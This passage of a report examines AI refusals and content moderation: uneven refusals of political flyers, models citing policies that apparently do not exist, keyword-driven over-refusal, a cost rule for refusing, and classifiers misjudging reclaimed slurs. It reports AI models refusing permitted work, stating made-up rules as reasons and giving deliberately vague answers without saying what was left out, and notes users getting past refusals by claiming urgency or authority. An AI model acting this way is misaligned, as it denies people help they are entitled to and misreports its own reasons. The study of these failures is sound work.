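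The tests also differed from ordinary use. The Board tested the models through programming interfaces, switched off the optional content filters and told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. All prompts were in English. A chatbot with its own filters and instructions could refuse more or less often than the tested models did.

The Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia and warns that models might not help demonstrators in Brisbane protest against events in China, but its flyer prompt placed the protest in China itself. That wording alone could reasonably suggest that the user was there and might go to prison for the flyer. This doesn't justify refusing, since the user may be a better judge of the danger than the model, but it makes the refusals easier to understand. Most models refused the limerick prompt, which mentioned no protest, less often than the flyer prompt.

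### Rules that seemed not to exist

Some refusals cited a law. When the Board asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro said it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to a monarch. Other refusals cited a general policy that the model applied to some leaders but not others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five flyers against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and in one refusal said its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country." Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote every flyer against Trump and Charles, but refused three of five against Xi Jinping and said it didn't produce content attacking world leaders.

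As far as the Board could tell, these rules did not exist. The Board cautions that a model's stated reason is not a reliable account of why it refused. A user who sees only the refusal about Xi would probably believe the rule was real and have no reason to try the same request with Trump's name. The Board wants companies to tell users when a law or policy has affected a reply.

### Caution or propaganda?

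The Board says it cannot determine the cause, but suggests that biases in the training data, later safety training and deliberate company choices could each contribute. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects, even if no one deliberately censored anything.

State propaganda in the training data is one possible cause of uneven refusals. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* that further trained Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave an answer more favorable to Beijing than the original model did almost 80% of the time. A modest amount of propaganda can evidently change a model's answers, but the experiment did not measure refusals.

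The opinions in the Board's study don't fit this explanation very well. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for flyers against Xi, but whenever it answered the question about supporting a restrictive government or its leaders, the answer was no, usually on human rights grounds. A model that had absorbed a bias toward these governments should have given more favorable answers. DeepSeek's models are an exception, since they always answered that there were no good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities.

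Excessive caution fits the evidence better. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for the freer countries. These explanations are no more trustworthy than the reasons models give for refusals, so they support the idea but don't prove it.

Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated Press asked several of the companies about the study and got no immediate replies. A month later, Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, Osmonbekov reports. The Board warns that its findings may not hold for later versions of the models. It published its prompts, so the test would be easy to repeat on those versions.

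### Where keywords stop explaining the pattern

Several of these errors resemble those of a keyword filter, which reacts to a word regardless of its meaning in the sentence. Llama 2 refused to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a computer program, because it would not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process". The refusal of the statement about Jewish pride and the flags on artificial sentences containing "gay" seem similar.

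However, offensive words do not seem to be the main trigger for wrongful flags. Proebsting and colleagues found that, other things being equal, the odds that Claude or Llama Guard would wrongly flag a text were about half as high if it contained a slur or slang term for a group. Such terms made no significant difference to OpenAI's flags.

Adding a second sensitive word didn't reliably increase refusals either. When Khorramrouz and Levy combined two groups with high refusal rates, as in "Mexican transgender men", the refusal rate was usually between the rates for each group alone. A filter that reacted to either word would refuse the combination at least as often as it refused either word alone.

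Leaders' names alone can't explain the political gap. The Board's opinion questions named the same people as its flyer requests, but the models refused those questions equally often for both sets of countries. Whether they refused depended on both the target and the task. The models also didn't simply follow local law. Turkey enforces laws against criticizing the authorities, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan. Taiwan protects free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four free countries.

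The clearest evidence that keywords alone don't explain unequal refusals comes from a test with pictures. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) showed six older image-reading models pictures of people from five ethnic groups and asked the same neutral questions about each. Four models answered almost everything. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. Because the questions were identical, their wording could not have caused the differences between groups. The gaps persisted when the researchers replaced AI-generated pictures with real photographs, though each set had only ten pictures per group.

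More broadly, models may learn to associate certain subjects with trouble, whether the subject appears as a word, a face or a country. This could explain the findings about both the photographs and Taiwan, which often comes up in disputes with China. But it could also explain almost any other result, and none of these studies tested it directly.

If it is right, correcting individual words will fix only part of the problem. OpenAI's filter had a ratio of 0.1 for non-Christian identity words in the artificial sentences, but 2.19 for text about non-Christians across all the short texts.

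## What does a wrong refusal cost, compared with a wrong removal?

A wrong refusal usually harms a person less than a wrong removal, because it happens in private and the person can try again. But a model may repeat the same refusal in every product built on it, and trying again is harder for some people than for others. How cautious an assistant should be depends on the harm done by its wrong refusals and the harm it might do by helping.

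### What the person loses

If Facebook deletes the birthday post from the first section, the friend and everyone else on the page miss it. The deletion may also count as a strike against the woman's account. If she sells cakes through that account, she could lose customers after enough strikes. Posting the message again can bring a harsher penalty, as Facebook warned the activist Carolyn Wysinger.

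If an assistant wrongly refuses to write a toast, no audience misses anything, and the user can reword the request at once, ask another assistant or write the toast herself. The difference from a wrong removal isn't always this clear, since AI companies also close accounts, and someone who depends on an assistant to write in a second language may stay silent in public without it.

Wrongly allowing a post also does harm differently from wrongly allowing an answer. A post mainly harms the people who see it, so a platform can limit the damage by taking it down later. An answer often harms nobody until the user acts on it. A locksmith can use lock-picking instructions harmlessly, but if the user is a burglar, the developer can't take them back. The assistant therefore has to guess what a stranger will do. Some answers are more like posts. If a model writes an essay demeaning Mexicans, most of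 the harm comes when the user publishes it, and a platform then has a second chance to stop it.

A model's mistakes can also spread across products. A post that Instagram removes may stay up on another site, but developers sell many operators access to the same model. If training has taught the model to refuse harmless questions about gay people, a greeting-card app, a school's tutoring program and a clinic's chatbot may all refuse them. A user who tries another product may unknowingly get the same model. Operators who notice the problem can correct some of it in their instructions.

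### When is it worth refusing?

A simple rule can weigh these costs. Let *p* be the probability that helping leads to harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *B* the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Helping costs *pH* on average. Refusing costs (1 − *p*)*B* on average, because a refusal is a mistake only if the user is legitimate. Refusing is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as:

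*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives a more general version for decisions such as whether to jail a defendant before trial. That version also counts the benefits of correct decisions, which are set to zero here.

If *B* is 1 and *H* is 9, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, so the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 10%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, so the units don't matter.

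If the possible harm is catastrophic, say *H* = 999,999, the threshold falls to one in a million. If each request carries a risk of one in 100,000, refusing them all turns away 99,999 legitimate users for every dangerous one. The rule still favours refusing, because those wrong refusals add up to 99,999 units of harm, while the single disaster would cause 999,999.

The same rule applies to removals. If the loss from wrongly deleting a harmless post is 3 instead of 1, and the harm is still 9, the threshold rises to 25%. For the same potential harm, a platform should therefore need stronger evidence to delete a post than an assistant needs to refuse a request. All these numbers are invented, and in practice people will disagree about *B* and *H*.

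### One threshold, two dialects

The rule also depends on a good estimate of *p*. Suppose a question about household chemicals carries a 6% risk of harm, whoever asks it. The model estimates 6% when the question is in mainstream English but 12% when it is in AAE. If the refusal threshold is 10% for everyone, the model refuses the question when it is in AAE and answers it when it is in mainstream English.

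Refusing all AAE speakers is unfair, and it also does more harm overall than helping them all. Out of 100 who ask, 94 are legitimate and six would do harm. Each wrong refusal counts as 1 unit of harm and each harmful user helped counts as 9, so refusing all 100 does 94 units of harm, while helping them all would have done 54.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that using an inaccurate score has the same effect as using the wrong threshold. If the model always doubles the risk for AAE, AAE speakers in effect face a threshold of 5% instead of 10%. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a case from Broward County, Florida, where a score for defendants' risk of reoffending ignored gender. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a judge who treated equal scores equally would have been harsher on women than on men with the same risk.

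Unequal false positive rates don't prove that a score is biased, because accurate scores can produce them too. Suppose a model estimates every risk correctly and refuses any request with a risk above 10%. One group sends 200 requests with a 20% risk and 800 with a 2% risk, while another sends 100 at 20% and 900 at 2%. The model refuses 160 harmless requests from the first group and 80 from the second, so their false positive rates are about 17% and 8%. A high suppression ratio in ordinary traffic is therefore weaker evidence of a biased score than a gap between matched prompts.

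### Severe risks

Answering some questions about biology or computer security could contribute to a disaster, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for refusing them, even though many harmless questions will be refused too. Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

Some refusals on these topics are still hard to justify. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an official cyber defense competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, although every request was legitimate. That rate alone doesn't show that the models were too cautious, since an attacker might send some of the same prompts. But the models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts with the same meaning but without those words. Prompts with the same meaning should carry about the same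 risk, so the severity of the possible harm can't explain the gap.

Severity doesn't justify treating one group of users more strictly than another either. A larger *H* lowers the threshold for everyone, but it doesn't make a person who writes in AAE more likely to cause harm. If two people pose the same risk and the model refuses only one, that person goes without help while the danger from the other remains. An attacker can also switch to whichever dialect gets answers, so the stricter treatment would fall mostly on honest users.

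The case is harder when a group really does pose a greater risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel support using traits such as gender when those traits make risk estimates more accurate. Courts have records of who reoffended, but developers are unlikely to have comparable records of catastrophic misuse by dialect or nationality, so their estimates could easily be stereotypes. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes considerations such as how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users would ask for it. These all concern the request rather than the sender's identity.

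### How users react to refusals

The cost *B* is hard to measure directly, but two studies show how much people dislike refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used data from Chatbot Arena, where visitors send a prompt to two AI models and choose the better reply. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort the replies in 49,938 comparisons.

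| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal for a technical reason | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

A typical technical reason for refusing was that the model had no access to live data. Users evidently minded these refusals less than ones that implied they had asked for something wrong. An ethical refusal beat an ordinary answer only 4% of the time.

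A low win rate doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, because someone who wants harmful help will also prefer the model that provides it. But OpenAI's moderation filter didn't flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Some of these were lighthearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games, so many of the refusals were probably unnecessary. Users were only slightly more forgiving of refusals when the filter did flag the prompt, preferring them 11% of the time instead of 7%.

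Chatbot Arena's visitors chose to test AI models, so they may not resemble other users. They also had a second reply on the screen, so a refusal rarely left them without help. The results therefore measure annoyance better than they measure the loss to someone who has no other source of help.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared different ways of refusing. They asked 480 people in the US to imagine sending various requests, and gave them a good or bad motive for each. For example, a participant who asked for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. Each participant rated eight replies that GPT-4o had written in advance, ranging from a flat refusal to a full answer.

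Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Their second choice was what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, a general reply without actionable details. Ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction were lower for partial compliance than for a full answer, but the drop was less than half as large as for a flat refusal. Refusals with an explanation rated between partial compliance and flat refusals.

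This result is less encouraging than it looks, because participants rated each reply immediately and never had to use it. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and the replies don't mention that anything was left out. Some of them would count as soft refusals in this report's terms. A person with a real need might be satisfied with such a reply at first, then discover that the advice was too vague to follow, whereas after an open refusal they would at least have known to look elsewhere.

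Zheng and colleagues also found that reward models often ranked partial compliance as the worst way to refuse, which could help explain why the assistants in the study seldom used it.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

When OpenAI switched to safe completion in 2025, it began deliberately training models to give partial answers. Under its earlier policy on illegal activity, a model refused if the prompt sought advice for wrongdoing or looked too much like a prompt that did. The new test is whether the reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods.

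To isolate the effect of this change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the replies from the safe-completion version as safe, compared with 87% from the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other reply in 30%.

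Models with the new training also made less dangerous mistakes. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole difference.

Judging the answer doesn't always give the user more information. GPT-5 openly declined to give technical details for the engineering-style fireworks prompt that o3 had answered in full. Instead, it offered safety standards, a checklist of questions for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. A licensed technician would have got more technical detail from o3.

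In principle, this approach should also reduce unequal refusals, because the danger of a set of instructions doesn't depend on the dialect of the person who asked for them. But Yuan and colleagues didn't report results for separate groups of users. A grader could still misread the reply itself, as in the toast example.

### Partial answers, labels and demotion

A partial answer can be better than a full answer or a refusal because it reduces both kinds of harm. Suppose the harm to a legitimate user is 0.3 instead of 1, and the harm from a dangerous user is 1 instead of 9. The table shows the average harm from each option for the question about household chemicals, at the true risk and at the exaggerated risk.

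| Option | Risk of 6% | Risk of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Partial answer | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Refusal | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The partial answer does the least harm in both columns, so the model would now treat speakers of both dialects the same, even though it still overestimates the risk for one dialect.

But the inequality could reappear in who gets partial answers. With these numbers, a partial answer becomes better than a full one once the risk exceeds about 3.6%. If the true risk is 2% but the model estimates 4% when a request is written in AAE, AAE speakers will get partial answers while everyone else gets full ones. They lose 0.3 instead of 1 from each mistake, but the mistakes are harder to notice and can now affect many ordinary requests that the model would never have refused outright.

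Platforms can similarly label or demote a post instead of removing it. A label leaves the post up and adds a notice for readers. The closest equivalent for an AI model is to answer with a warning. In Chatbot Arena, answers with warnings did about as well as ordinary answers overall, but won only 27% of direct matchups between the two.

Unlike a refusal or a removal, a partial answer changes the content. A demoted post stays intact and its author can still share a link to it, but a user who gets a partial answer never receives the missing part.

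Demotion and unannounced partial compliance share a weakness because the person affected may not notice either one. Someone whose post was demoted may think that nobody liked it. Assistants can avoid this more easily than platforms, since they can state in the reply what they left out.

### Can't people just rephrase?

If users can get help by rewording a request, a wrong refusal is probably trivial for many of them. The woman who wants a toast, for example, might add that her friend calls himself queer and get the toast within a minute.

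*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 249,834 conversations on Claude's website, provides the best large-scale evidence on what users do next. About half the conversations contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. When users corrected the model or supplied missing information, the outcome was productive 61.8% of the time. When they only reworded the request, the outcome was unproductive 19.8% of the time, rising to 40.4% when they rephrased after removing an image.

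Most of this friction was unrelated to refusals, so these figures give only a rough idea of how often rephrasing works. Anthropic had also removed conversations it judged to have broken its usage policies, and some of those judgments could have been wrong. The analysis also couldn't track users who gave up and left the site.

Rephrasing a refused question well takes some skill. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models become more helpful when a refused user asks again. In one scenario, a simulated user has to make the question "sound safer and more legitimate" without complaining about the refusal. A real user would have to work out that strategy alone, often from a refusal that doesn't explain what went wrong, and would need enough English to carry it out.

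People who write less fluent English are already at a disadvantage. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open models writing requests translated from Chinese into English of varying quality. Less fluent prompts got worse answers, mostly because of vocabulary and organization rather than spelling. Each aspect of fluency had a modest effect, with a one-point improvement on a four-point scale raising answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. The researchers didn't study refusals, but they point out that users who need extra turns to get an equally good answer spend more time and effort.

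Research on voice recognition gives a better idea of how repeated failure affects people. Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects for *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026). When a device failed to understand them, 82.8% repeated themselves and 49.8% stopped using the technology. Many of those who stopped must have come back to it or used something else, because all participants said they used voice technology regularly. Some blamed themselves even though they knew the devices weren't designed for people like them. One reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language."

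*I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that 28 of 30 African American users had changed how they spoke so that a device would understand them, and five blamed themselves for its errors. These figures probably overstate how common the experience is, because the researchers chose people who already believed that their speech caused errors.

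Some people seem to adapt to chatbots in a similar way, although a misheard command isn't a refusal and typing is different from speaking. In interviews for *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), one participant described people who text in AAE but don't feel comfortable using it with ChatGPT. If they switch to standard English before they start, a company's records will contain few refusals of AAE and no sign of the effort of switching.

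We can express these differences as differences in *B*. Suppose a task is worth an hour of the user's time. A confident user spends a minute rewording a refused request and has a 5% chance of giving up, for an average loss of four minutes. A less confident user spends three minutes and has a 50% chance of giving up, for an average loss of 33 minutes. If the model also wrongly refuses the less confident user twice as often, that user loses more than 16 times as much time overall, but a comparison of refusal rates alone would show only a doubling.

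Easy rephrasing also weakens the case for refusing, because a dishonest user can invent the same sentence that an honest user adds to get past a refusal. Shao and colleagues found one group of users who tried to get past refusals by claiming urgency or authority, and an honest nurse in a hurry might write much the same thing. A refusal that can be overcome this way hinders honest users little but also prevents little harm. Filters that still block reworded requests may stop more attackers, but they also force honest users to find help elsewhere.

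## Can context separate in-group language from abuse?

Context can often separate in-group language from abuse, but knowing who is speaking helps less than people tend to expect. Members of the same community disagree about individual posts, the models in published tests made limited use of the speaker's identity, and an assistant can't verify what users say about themselves. The purpose and target of a request are often better guides, and an assistant usually knows more about them than a platform knows about the purpose and target of a post.

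In what follows, an insider is a member of the group that a slur targets, and an outsider is anyone else.

### The same words from two speakers

In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, a hint about the author's dialect or race made annotators less likely to call a tweet offensive. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues tested the effect of identity more directly in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024). They collected tweets in which people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles seemed to use a slur harmlessly, and replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates. They then filled the blanks with eight slurs, including "queer", "dyke" and "sissy". Transgender and non-binary annotators judged each text twice, once as if an insider had written it and once as if an outsider had.

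They rated 15.5% of the texts harmful when the author was an insider and 82.4% when the author was an outsider.

Part of this gap comes from the annotators' instructions. Most of the definition of harm they were given applied only to outsiders, so an insider's use of a slur didn't count as harmful just because it was pejorative. The exceptions are therefore more informative than the averages, and they show that the slur's purpose and target also mattered. Annotators were less likely to object when an outsider was quoting someone, recalling an incident, discussing the word or answering abuse, and more likely to object when an insider applied the slur to somebody else.

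### How much do insiders agree?

If identity matters this much, insiders could label the training data. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether insiders agree well enough for this to work. (IYKYK stands for "if you know, you know".) They chose 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a slur for women). Twenty-one people from the targeted communities each labelled the posts for one slur.

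The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose annotators answer a yes-or-no question and half of the answers are "yes". Two answers picked at random will differ 50% of the time. If two annotators judging the same post differ 40% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. They agree on 60% of posts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

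Across all the questions, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The table shows some of the individual questions.

| Question | B-word | F-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur aimed at? | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| If the author is an insider, is the slur reclaimed? | 0.21 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| If the author is an insider, should a model report the post as hate speech? | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
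| If the author is an outsider, should a model report it? | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Agreement was still poor on the last three questions, which specify the author's identity. So even a platform that knew every author's identity would have to decide whose interpretation to follow.

More context would have resolved some of the disagreements. One annotator read a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Some posts used "fag" in the British sense of a cigarette, and one paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. Other disagreements were about the words themselves. A transgender interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to gay men who aren't transgender. A survey would probably have counted this interviewee as an insider, but that description was wrong for them.

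Chance and colleagues recruited a small and unusual sample of annotators through professional networks for people in AI, gave them no training, and did not set out to represent whole communities. Some spoke English as a second language. The annotators in the study by Dorn and colleagues agreed much more, scoring 0.80 on a similar measure when they assumed the author was an insider. Those annotators had a detailed written definition of harm, whereas Chance and colleagues asked people what they themselves would want reported. Insiders can evidently apply a shared rule fairly consistently, but they disagree about what the rule should be.

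This makes a majority vote an unreliable standard. If five of nine annotators call a post reclaimed, its training label will be "reclaimed", and a model that gives the label the other four chose will be marked wrong. Chance and colleagues argue that developers should treat this disagreement as information about the community rather than as error.

### Telling a model who is speaking

A classifier with no information about the author has to score a post under some implicit assumption about who wrote it. Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word fit the assumption that the author is an outsider. On average, its score differed by 0.14 from the share of annotators who would report the post if an outsider had written it, and by 0.42 from the share who would report it if an insider had. It scored none of these posts below 0.40.

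Dorn and colleagues tried to correct this assumption in three older language models by telling them about the author. The first version of the prompt contained the definition of harm and the text. The second added a statement that an insider had written the text. The third also included four worked examples with explanations. In one, a transgender author described a customer who refused to pay for coffee because a "transvestite" was serving her. According to the explanation, it isn't harmful for a transgender person to recount being called a slur.

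The statement about identity did not help Llama 2. The published scores imply that the model wrongly flagged roughly 70% of the harmless texts without the statement and about 77% with it. With the worked examples, the rate fell to about 21%. Llama 2 also caught fewer of the harmful texts, down from 92% to 78%, so the examples made it more lenient in general, but the drop in false positives was much larger. GPT-3.5 also improved with the examples, while Mistral's overall score got worse.

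So these models could use the author's identity to some extent, but they needed to be shown how it should affect the decision. Dorn and colleagues draw a bleaker conclusion, emphasizing how poor the scores remained. They also report that the models did even worse on texts with clear signs of an insider, such as "some of us". But only about 15 of those 464 texts were harmful, so almost any flag would be a mistake. When converted to false positive rates, the figures suggest that Llama 2, told nothing about the author, wrongly flagged about 45% of the harmless texts with these signs, compared with 70% of all harmless texts, so it seems to have picked up some of the signs.

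### Putting the policy in the prompt

A platform can also explain reclaimed language in its moderation rules. With policy in the prompt, the platform gives a language model those rules as text to interpret for each case, instead of training a classifier on labelled examples. If the rules don't mention reclaimed slurs, the platform can add a sentence about them the same day. This approach is becoming more important as Perspective shuts down and platforms look for replacements.

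*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested it on the same 300 posts. The study compared four general models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2, with four moderation filters: OpenAI's, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard, from the research institute AI2. Each system classified each post as reclaimed or derogatory, and the researchers compared its answers with the annotators' majority vote.

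Across all three slurs, the systems' Cohen's kappa scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Like alpha, kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. For the n-word, the best score was 0.04 and nearly all the others were negative. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's filter did better, and only when their prompts included definitions.

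A moderation filter can misapply a sensible policy. Llama Guard 3's policy prohibits text that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for characteristics such as race. Friendly use of reclaimed slurs among insiders does neither, yet the filter flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates.

Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed in Black communities. Their evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. The systems' agreement with the majority label was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, but the annotators' agreement with one another followed the same pattern. On whether an n-word post was reclaimed, the annotators' alpha was −0.03, no better than chance, so the majority labels for that question are mostly noise that even an excellent model couldn't match. The models may well be worse at classifying Black users' posts, as Perspective's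 scores suggest, but these labels can't establish that.

The researchers then gave the systems a longer prompt that defined a reclaimed slur as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and a derogatory slur as an expression of a low opinion of someone. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's filter moved closer to the majority, while Llama 3 and a smaller model, WildChat, moved further away. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard couldn't be adjusted this way, which is why Chance and Chang favour systems whose policies are visible and editable.

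Even the improvements are hard to credit to the definitions alone, because the longer prompt also told the models to assume that the writer of each post was an insider. The annotators had made the same assumption when they labelled the posts, but the shorter prompt didn't mention it. Some models may have improved simply because the longer prompt gave them the annotators' assumption.

The definitions had a clearer effect on the explanations. With the short prompt, the models described the b-word as playful or affectionate in some posts and linked reclaimed uses of the f-word to LGBTQ identity. With the longer prompt, they explained reclaimed uses of all three slurs in terms of identity, camaraderie and pride, whatever the post. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive term in their explanations of why n-word posts were *derogatory*. An explanation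 that repeats the policy is therefore poor evidence that the model applied it, and a moderator who checks only the explanations could mistakenly believe that the new definitions had worked.

### How ShieldGemma improved by flagging less

ShieldGemma seemed to benefit the most. It estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy, and Chance and Chang counted anything above 0.5 as derogatory. When they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

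F1 combines the share of reclaimed posts a system recognizes with how often it is right when it calls a post reclaimed. Here it equals twice the number of reclaimed posts let through, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the system's mistakes. The first two rows of this table use invented counts for 59 reclaimed posts and 41 derogatory ones, chosen to reproduce ShieldGemma's scores.

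| | Reclaimed posts let through | Derogatory posts let through | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 20 of 59 | 10 of 41 | 0.45 |
| Amended policy | 40 of 59 | 26 of 41 | 0.64 |
| No filter at all | 59 of 59 | 41 of 41 | 0.74 |

In this example, the amended filter is worse at distinguishing reclaimed posts from derogatory ones. It lets through 68% of the reclaimed posts and 63% of the derogatory ones, up from 34% and 24%. Most of the posts are reclaimed, so flagging fewer posts of both kinds still raises the filter's F1, and switching it off would raise the score further.

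Chance and Chang found that the amendment lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They call this a uniform drop that doesn't improve the filter's ability to distinguish the two. "Uniform" is a bit strong, since the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, and the filter may have become slightly better at telling them apart. But a platform could get much of the same benefit by raising its threshold, without mentioning reclaimed language, and would run the same risk of missing real abuse.

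The audit has other limits. Its models are old by the standards of late 2026, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Chance and Chang also tried only one set of definitions and gave the models no worked examples, although such examples had helped two of the three models in the earlier study.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but this is a rather unfair test of moderation, because AI2 built it mainly to judge people's requests to an AI model, and a tweet isn't a request. The result is more worrying for assistants, because a filter of this kind may check a user's message before the model answers. Someone who pastes a similar post into a chat and asks for help with the spelling could trigger the filter, though Chance and Chang didn't test that.

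### What an assistant can find out

An assistant seldom has to judge a sentence in isolation, because it can read the rest of the conversation and the operator's instructions, and it can ask the user questions. A user who pastes in a poem and mentions Friday's drag show has told the assistant the poem's purpose and audience, information the annotators never had.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, to take account of contextual cues and the user's history, and to interpret requests "assuming positive intent". Context can also relax a default implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. If the intent is unclear, the model should make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate, but avoid trivial ones.

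These rules are from the October 2025 version. OpenAI has updated the document twice since, and its summaries of the changes don't mention hateful content or the assumption of good intent. The August 2026 update clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which could affect how it treats some claims by users.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the main rules in an early 2025 version of the spec, including one to avoid hateful content "directed at protected groups". Under that wording, the target matters, so a slur alone isn't enough to make a text hateful.

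The two companies seem to differ on what a model should infer when an operator's instructions don't cover a request. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant in a recipe app turns down a question about sports news because it is off-topic. Anthropic's constitution leans towards helping. thezvi writes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that an assistant set up to support a software product can typically answer a general coding question too. The examples aren't quite parallel, since coding is closer to software support than sport is to cooking. Still, if a user brought a poem containing a slur to a narrowly focused app, one company's model might help and the other's might politely refuse because the poem was off-topic, regardless of the slur.

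Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* warns that Claude's outputs may fall short of its ideals, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Both documents are therefore evidence only of what the companies intend.

### "I'm allowed to say it"

The Model Spec could support two responses to a user who writes, "I'm gay, so it's fine to use the word." The claim is context, which the model should consider. But it is also an argument about how a rule applies, and users generally shouldn't be able to argue the model into reinterpreting a higher-ranking rule. A sensible compromise is to take the claim into account without treating it as permission for whatever the user asks next.

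The model can't check the claim. When a business connects its own software to the model, the input may not even show whether a separate human user exists.

A claim that anyone can make also loses its value once people learn that it works. Suppose 100 people ask for a message containing a slur, and ten of them want to abuse someone. Thirty of the 90 honest users mention that they are insiders, and one of the ten abusers falsely says the same. Only one of the 31 people making the claim is an abuser, about 3%, so the claim is reassuring. If the other nine abusers learn to make it too, the figure rises to ten in 40, or 25%. Honest insiders would then look more suspicious than if they had not mentioned being insiders. These numbers are invented, but any rule that rewards an unverifiable claim can have the same problem.

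Honest users may also have good reasons not to disclose their identities. Sexuality and gender identity are sensitive, and revealing them is dangerous in some countries. Disclosing an identity can also backfire with software. Gemma refused a user more often if he said he was Black, and one person Chance and colleagues interviewed reported losing a Facebook Marketplace account because their profile contained the word "trans". Having the system guess users' identities would be worse. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities, even to improve moderation, because it would support surveillance.

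If an assistant needs to ask something, "Who is going to read this?" is therefore a better question than "Are you gay?" because it is less intrusive and the answer is usually more useful. But the user has to send an extra message to answer it, so asking mainly gay users would create a small disparity of its own.

### Whose voice is it?

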